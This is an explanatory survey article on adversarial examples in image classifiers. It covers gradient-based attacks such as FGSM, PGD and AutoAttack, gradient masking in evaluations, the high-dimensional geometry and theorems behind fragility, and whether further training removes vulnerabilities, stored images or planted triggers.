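# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: why they arise and whether further training removes them

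## What an adversarial example is, and what it would mean for training to remove it

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, although the model classified the original correctly. The two images usually look the same to a person. Networks trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures have such examples even when they do very well on unaltered pictures. Similar attacks predate deep learning. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and others pointed out that spammers could get mail past a simple filter by adding innocuous words. Researchers still disagree about why changes too small to see can cause errors in image classifiers. They also disagree about whether more training would remove these errors, partly because they mean different things by "remove".

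### Training moves the weights, an attack moves the image

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel or for each colour value of a pixel. It returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Its weights, thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, determine how pixel values turn into scores. Training sets the weights using a loss, a single number that is large when the scores disagree with the correct label and close to zero when they agree. (The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.) The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. A training step computes this gradient on a small batch of labelled images and moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, so that the loss on those images falls.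 Ordinary training consists mostly of repeating this step many thousands of times.

An attack also uses the gradient of the loss, but to change the pixels instead of the weights. The loss depends on both, so one can hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, writes the gradient for the weights θ as ∇θL and the gradient for the image x as ∇ₓL. Training uses ∇θL to lower the loss, while an attacker uses ∇ₓL to raise it.

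Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal definition. Let g be a classifier, let gₖ(x) be its score for class k, and let x be an image that g correctly assigns to class c. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c, and d(x, z) ≤ ε, and every value in z lies between 0 and 1.

In words, the top-scoring class for z is no longer c, the distance between x and z is within the perturbation budget ε, and z is still a valid image. If we write z as x + δ, the attacker is looking for a perturbation δ whose size, or norm, is at most ε.

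The choice of norm determines which changes a budget allows. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 allows every colour value to change at once, each by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly change. Common L∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes) and 0.3 on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits).

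A budget of 0.3 allows visible changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defend a budget nearly as large, 0.25, on the grounds that each MNIST pixel is effectively either ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. The definition therefore identifies a fault in the classifier only when the budget is too small to change the correct answer.

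### The experiments of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they studied three groups of networks. On MNIST they used linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network that learns, without labels, to reproduce its input). On ImageNet they used AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier. Finally, they attached a car detector to QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights that had learned without labels from about ten million YouTube images.

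For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f(x) is the label that the network assigns and m is the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is hard. So they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead, keeping the pixels in their valid range. The first term penalises the size of the change and the second pulls the network's answer towards l. They tried different values of c, which sets the balance between the two, until the result landed in class l. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that follows gradients while keeping a running estimate of curvature.

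The method worked on every network and every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and AlexNet classified every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units from 100% to zero on its training images. The linear classifier with the heaviest penalty on large weights needed the largest distortion, 0.14, but it also misclassified a fifth of unaltered test digits. By comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Whether a change causes errors therefore depends far more on its direction than on its size.

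The attacker deliberately searches for an error by changing only the image. The network's weights stay fixed, so the error was already there. It came from training that optimized only for correct labels on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that nothing in the usual training objective asks a network to withstand such attacks. This procedure does not fit the claim, which turns up in arguments about AI alignment, that somebody trained these errors in on purpose.

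Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are an accident of a single training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves, trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then made adversarial examples for each network and tested them on the others. Images made for the first network produced 26.2% errors on the other network trained on the same half, and 5.9% on the network trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same size produced between 2.2% and 2.6%, which is roughly the error rate on clean digits. At this size, then, the examples do transfer to a network trained on different data, but only weakly. Enlarging the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 in the same direction raised the two error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still had almost no effect.

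Separately trained networks thus share some of their weak directions, even when they share no training data. Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. They suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They did not know how often such inputs occur.

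### One step or many

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the fixed weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient, with one entry per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The formula comes from approximating the loss near x as linear. If the loss were exactly linear there, this would be the strongest attack an L∞ budget allows. The attack's success was part of the argument that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly.

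The method is crude but effective. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal. The slope of the loss at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of ε.

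Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back to the nearest point within the budget around the original. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. For example, with a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the step size is 2, two upward steps take it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can come down again, which cannot happen in the one-step attack.

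The outcome depends on the settings. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses fairly typical ones to measure robustness on small images of clothing. The attack takes twenty steps of a quarter of the budget each, is repeated from three random starting points, and is scored by the worst result for each image. To find out whether restarts matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They granted that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist where gradient methods do not find them, and other researchers later found networks on which PGD fails badly.

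### Why a weak attack flatters a network

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. Mądry and colleagues report both for a CIFAR-10 network which they had hardened by training it on PGD images, at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
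|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Gradient sign, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The rows differ only in the search method. When one attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

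Relying on a one-step attack can give a very wrong answer about what further training does. Gomes tested a ResNet-18, a common image network, after 20 epochs (passes through the training images) of ordinary training and again after 100. Both networks scored 0% under a strong set of attacks. Under the one-step attack, accuracy was 3% after the shorter training and 43% after the longer, which on its own would suggest that longer training had removed a good part of the problem. Gomes's percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests a test sample of a couple of hundred images, but sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between 43% and 0%.

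The extreme case is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain but the network's gradients are of no use for finding them. Gomes explains this using the decision boundary, the border in image space where the network's answer changes. In a truly robust network the boundary lies farther from the image, whereas in a masked one it is as close as before but the gradient points somewhere else. A network that Gomes trained on one-step adversarial examples had an accuracy of 71% on clean images, 77% under the one-step attack, and 0% under PGD. Along the gradient direction, the loss of such networks rises sharply close to the image and then drops again, so an attack that uses its whole budget in one step lands beyond the peak.

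Masking can also come from rounding. When a network assigns a probability of almost 1 to the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero, and the computer may store it as exactly zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant causes this without changing any decision. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence in which nearly every entry of the gradient had vanished this way. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

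Sometimes the design of the defence masks the gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong because some operation has no usable derivative, gradients that vary at random because the network or its input does, and gradients that vanish or explode over a very long chain of computation. Attackers can get around each kind. If a defence first passes the image through a clean-up function that has no usable derivative but changes the picture very little, the attacker runs the clean-up as usual when computing the scores, but treats it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but good enough over many steps. If the gradients are random, the attacker averages them over many draws. Seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference relied on these effects, and the new attacks broke six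 of the seven completely and one in part.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the gradient beat those with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, a larger budget does not help the attacker, and an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but people began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that a defence can show none of the five signs and still owe its apparent robustness to masking.

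The more practical answer has been to use several different kinds of attack. AutoAttack, built by Croce and Hein, combines four and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any one of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget, halve them when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. One raises cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss made of ratios between score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary instead of the worst point within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help.

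Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random component. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the full set of attacks. The robust accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

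AutoAttack is still a set of attacks, so its result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists the best known accuracy for each model next to the AutoAttack figure. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound, and such proofs are rare at useful budgets. Croce and Hein mention one MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96% on it, so the true value lies between those two figures.

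### Three things that can survive training

Suppose that developers know their network has adversarial examples, and train it further. Whether the examples "survive" can then mean three different things.

The *vulnerability* remains if a new search against the retrained weights still finds errors within the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy under a strong attack measures this.

A *stored image* is a particular altered picture made for the network's old weights. It survives training if the network still misclassifies it with the new weights. Checking this only requires running the network on the picture again, not searching for a new alteration.

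A *planted trigger* survives if the chosen pattern still makes the network give a response that somebody deliberately built into it (a backdoor). Testing this means adding the pattern to new images and counting how often the network gives that response. The pattern need not be small, so the budget may not apply to it.

A network can classify stored adversarial examples correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones, as two networks trained on different halves of MNIST show. Images made to mislead the first network misled the second 5.9% of the time, so a test on those images would have put the second network's accuracy at about 94%. A search aimed at the second network itself, with changes just as small, reduced its accuracy to zero. If a network learns to classify its old adversarial examples correctly, that is therefore weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone. Training changes the weights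 and moves the decision border, so images made to sit just past the old border may now lie on the correct side of the new one.

"Further training" is just as vague. It can mean more steps on the same images, new data or a new task, a larger model, or adversarial training, which perturbs the images again at every step against the current weights. The three questions apply separately to each.

| Further training | Vulnerability | Stored image | Planted trigger |
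|---|---|---|---|
| More steps on the same images | Does a strong attack, aimed at each later set of weights, succeed less often? | Do the later weights of the same network still misread it? | Does the response fade, and are the images that planted it still in the training set? |
| New data or tasks | Does a new search still succeed, on the new task as well as the old? | Does the picture still mislead the network after its weights have adapted? | Does clean new data overwrite the response or leave it alone? |
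| Larger models | Do bigger networks resist an equally strong attack better? | Does a picture made for the small network transfer to the big one? | Does the bigger network learn the response from the same tampered data? |
| Adversarial training | Does robust accuracy hold against attacks that training did not use? | Does the network now classify the old picture correctly? | Does practice against small perturbations affect a pattern outside the budget? |

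The row for larger models differs from the others because a bigger network normally starts from fresh weights, so a trigger can reach it only through the data. Adversarial training has a more basic difference, which is that only it includes the attack in the loss. In the other three, each training step still lowers the loss on images as they appear in the dataset, so any gain in robustness would be a by-product.

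## Why high-dimensional geometry puts errors close to ordinary images

Ordinary training corrects a classifier only on the images in its dataset, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Several researchers have argued that the large number of dimensions explains much of why adversarial examples exist, because it allows errors to lie close to nearly every image and still be so rare that random sampling never finds one. Parts of this argument have been proved, but mostly for simplified data or untrained networks. The evidence that it applies to real photographs comes from measurements.

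### Small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change every value by at most ε and wants a higher total. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each change then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the total rises by

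ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any one value is ε however big the image is, but the effect on the total grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main cause of adversarial examples.

With n = 3,072 values, an average weight of m = 0.01 and a budget of ε = 8/255, each value contributes about 0.0003 on average, but together they move the total by 0.96. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the total would typically move by εm√n, or 0.017, which is 55 times less.

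Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered by 0.25 per pixel. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights, which a person would not guess had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, a deep network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers filled one wide stretch of the path. This does not fit Szegedy and colleagues' picture of errors scattered like the rational numbers. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction matters more than the exact point, two networks with similar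 learned weights will share many errors. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an image made for the deep one, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Averaging networks did not help much. An ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of images designed to mislead the whole group, so the errors are not just quirks of single networks.

There is evidence that the linear explanation is not exactly true. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides image space into regions and is exactly linear inside each. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions. It also found that a path in the gradient-sign direction crosses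 significantly more regions than a path in a random direction, and concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false. It is false as an exact statement, but the slope may change only a little at each crossing, and small contributions still add up as long as the slope keeps most of its size. Measured distances to the nearest error suggest that a linear model is often a fair approximation.

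### Near, and almost never met by chance

The same linear classifier shows how an error can be close to an image yet practically impossible to hit at random. A step of length r (in L2 norm) straight towards the decision boundary changes the score by r‖w‖₂. Suppose this is twice the change the attacker needs, so the boundary is only r/2 away.

Now replace the deliberate step with random noise of the same typical length. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value has a length close to σ√n, so we set σ = r/√n. This noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ = r‖w‖₂/√n. To flip the answer, it has to change the score by r‖w‖₂/2 in the right direction. That is √n/2 standard deviations, or 27.7 when n is 3,072. The probability that a standard normal variable Z exceeds such a large value is roughly

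P(Z > 27.7) ≈ e^(−27.7²/2) / (27.7 × √(2π)) ≈ e^(−384) / 69.5 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹.

Adding random noise would not find this error, although it is only half as far from the original image as the noisy images are. Noise of length r is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads toward the error. The noise therefore typically moves the image only about r/55 along that direction, much less than the r/2 needed to reach the error.

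Training on noisy copies of the images is therefore a poor way to find such errors. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST by randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 from each pixel during training. The network misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images made with the gradient-sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. When the noise was drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, the error rate was 90.4%.

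### What errors in noise imply

Real image classifiers do make errors in random noise, and far more often than once in 10¹⁶⁹ tries. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the calculation round and asked how near the closest error should be, given how often a network fails on noisy copies of an image. For a flat boundary the answer is exact:

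d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

d is the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. It is negative when μ is less than one half. The table applies the formula to images with 3,072 values and noise with σ = 0.1. At that noise level, a noisy copy typically lies 5.54 from the original.

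| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error, in units of σ | Distance when σ = 0.1 | How many times farther away the noisy copies are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 0.37 | 15 |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 0.48 | 12 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 27.7 | 2.77 | 2 |

Cutting the error rate on noisy images from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance to the boundary, so an attacker needs a perturbation only twice as long. The number of dimensions matters because the length of the noise grows with √n, while the distance to the boundary stays the same because its formula does not include n. In three dimensions, the noisy copies would lie 0.17 from the original, closer than the error at 0.23.

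Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained ordinarily and some on noisy images, and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

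The formula fits single images only loosely. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one ImageNet picture of a panda, the classifier labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality replaces the approximation with an exact bound. If a set of errors E, of any shape, contains a share μ (below one half) of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to E is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and it equals this maximum when the boundary is flat. For any classifier with a 1% error rate in noise, the median distance is therefore at most about 2.3σ. Ford and colleagues also measured this distance, running a 200-step PGD search from each of 1,000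 noisy copies per image, and all five networks they examined were close to the limit.

The theorem does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error. It allows a classifier that is right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond that distance. The typical noisy copy is then only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Trained networks, however, have been observed to have boundaries that look more like planes than like shells around each image.

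One exception is an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, which resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. Robustness to small perturbations and accuracy in noise usually improve together, though, and Ford and colleagues suggest using noise as an easy check on defences. Several published ImageNet defences whose apparent robustness came from gradient masking had not improved accuracy in noise at all.

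Nearly eliminating errors on noisy images is difficult, even with training on such images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of up to σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Two spheres, and errors that no test set contains

With photographs, nobody can write down the distribution of the data or the correct boundary between classes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task in which both are known, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, so a spherical boundary with the same centre and any radius between the two separates the classes perfectly.

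Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so that the altered point still belongs to the original class and could have occurred in the data. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors.

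They also proved a limit like the one for noise. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, the limit they plot is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so on this task errors can be much farther away only if they are enormously rarer. They trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five amounts of data and four random starts for each combination. The measured distances were close to the limit throughout, so the architecture is unlikely to be the cause.

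A simpler network shows how these rare errors arise. It squares its inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z values are the coordinates of the point after a rotation and the α values depend on the weights. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of the 500 α values were outside that range. On a random point, all 500 coordinates have about the same influence, so values that are too high cancel values that are too low. An attacker shifts the point towards the coordinates whose α is too high, and the cancellation fails.

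With unlimited fresh data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. But Gilmer and colleagues also started it with every α correct and trained it further. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The training loss, cross-entropy, falls as confidence on typical points rises, even when every answer is already right, and the easiest way to raise that confidence moved some α values out of range.

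The limit applies only if the classifier makes some errors, and the task does not make errors unavoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack, with a modest amount of training data. The method relies on the fact that two random points on the same high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about √2 times its radius apart. If one links every pair of points whose distance is at most slightly more than √2 times the inner sphere's radius, nearly all pairs on the inner sphere are linked, while the points on the outer sphere have no links.

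The limit is also much less strict for real data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors by cutting the space with a plane across the direction in which MNIST digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the digits, yet lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network that they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3, about a fifth as far. Unlike spheres, which look the same in all directions, handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most, so a classifier could in principle keep its errors farther from most digits.

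### Theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable

Other researchers have tried to show that even a classifier without errors must have adversarial examples. The best-known result is from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018), which treats an image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. In high dimensions, any region that fills less than half of the cube has most of its volume close to its border, an effect known as concentration of measure. A classifier with more than two classes normally gives most of them less than half the cube each. A small change is then usually enough to move a random image from such a class into another.

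In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, give after correcting a misprint, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and the probability would exceed 99% at a distance of ε = 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over 3,072 values, alters each by less than five of 255 brightness steps. This guarantee is for the L2 norm. Shafahi and colleagues could prove much less on the cube for L∞ budgets, the usual kind for images.

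The argument depends on U, the peak density of a class. A class with a low peak density has to cover a substantial part of the cube, where nearly every point looks like static. Photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their peak density is high. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into subsets of very small volume. This packing is necessary but not sufficient, because the classes must also lie far enough apart. They also point out that people are quite robust at visual tasks, which would be strange if robustness were impossible. (They call this packing "concentration" as well, although it undermines the arguments from concentration of measure.)

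Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real image classes are packed. They fitted the smallest box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary, and expressed its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At 0.80, a class occupies about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. U is then so large that the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change exceeds roughly 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. Actual attacks needed a mean squared change of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

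These volumes are rough estimates because there were too few photographs to measure a box in thousands of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rotated, cropped and otherwise altered the photographs to get at least 30,000 images per class. A box around altered copies of 300 seed photographs may well be smaller than the true class, but the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply at the scale of real attacks.

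The theorem fails for these images, but the trend it predicts still appears. The same group shrank each photograph to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, some with defences, on three collections. The mean squared change needed to mislead a network on 90% of the images fell consistently as the pictures got larger. Part of this fall comes from the choice of measure. Mean squared change is the squared L2 length of the change divided by the number of values in the picture. A 400 by 400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one, so if the L2 distance to the nearest error stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the way the networks are built.

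### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems covers networks with random weights, which is how networks start out before training. These theorems consider a single fixed input, so they need no assumption about how images are distributed. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams proved that some tiny change to the input will change the answer of a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Proofs for convolutional networks came later.

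*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that these networks have adversarial examples. The simplest case is a network whose units are odd functions, so that reversing the sign of every input value reverses the sign of the output. Leaving aside outputs of exactly zero, half of all rotated versions of an input then get each answer. In high dimensions, any set that contains half of all rotations comes close to nearly all the others, so almost every rotated version has a near neighbour with the opposite answer. The same is very likely true of the original input, because the first layer's weights are random. The paper also covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. The proof doesn't give a method for finding the nearby input.

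Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supply the method and a shorter distance. They prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the answer of a random convolutional network, and that for typical inputs with N values the step is of the order of ‖x‖/√N. For a 32 by 32 colour image, that is about 1/55 of the image's own length, times a constant that depends on the architecture. In outline, the proof has three steps:

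1. The output at x is small, at most some constant a.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The third step is a provable form of the linear explanation, at least for random weights. Around any given input, a large random network is nearly linear over a distance long enough to flip the sign of its output.

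An untrained network has learned nothing from data, so its fragility cannot come from non-robust features (patterns in real images that predict the label but that a small change can reverse). Random weights and many dimensions are enough to put a decision boundary near every input. But an untrained network's answers are no better than chance, so an "adversarial example" here is only a nearby input that the network classifies differently.

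Neither theorem clearly covers ordinary pictures, because a colour photograph has three channels at each position. The distance in Daniely's theorem shrinks as the number of channels grows, and Daniely and Mehalel's theorem requires that number to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Daniely and Mehalel also exclude ReLU units, although they expect their result to hold for networks that use them.

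The theorems describe networks with random weights, before training changes them, so they do not show that trained networks must be equally fragile. Adversarial training produces convolutional networks that are far more robust than ordinary ones, so the architecture alone does not determine how close errors are to ordinary images. Ordinary training plausibly leaves much of the initial fragility in place because nothing in its loss would remove it, but these proofs do not establish this. Daniely mentions separate theorems about trained networks, which so far concern networks with two layers.

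### The size of the set that a network calls "cat"

The most recent geometric account compares the images a network assigns to a class with those people would assign to it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They argue that this set has far too many dimensions. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network would accept as cats exponentially many images that no person would. If the set nearly fills the space, every image of something else lies close to it.

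To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and D if they vary equally in all D directions. The other estimate uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

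For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the two measures were about 10 and 20. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar results, and its figures for a string of gibberish were indistinguishable from those for "a photo of a bedroom".

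Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them to reduce this dimension. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. The ratio was lower in a few classes. For example, the "deer" samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy had a ratio of 80, and a person could recognise them as deer. Samples from high-dimensional sets looked like static.

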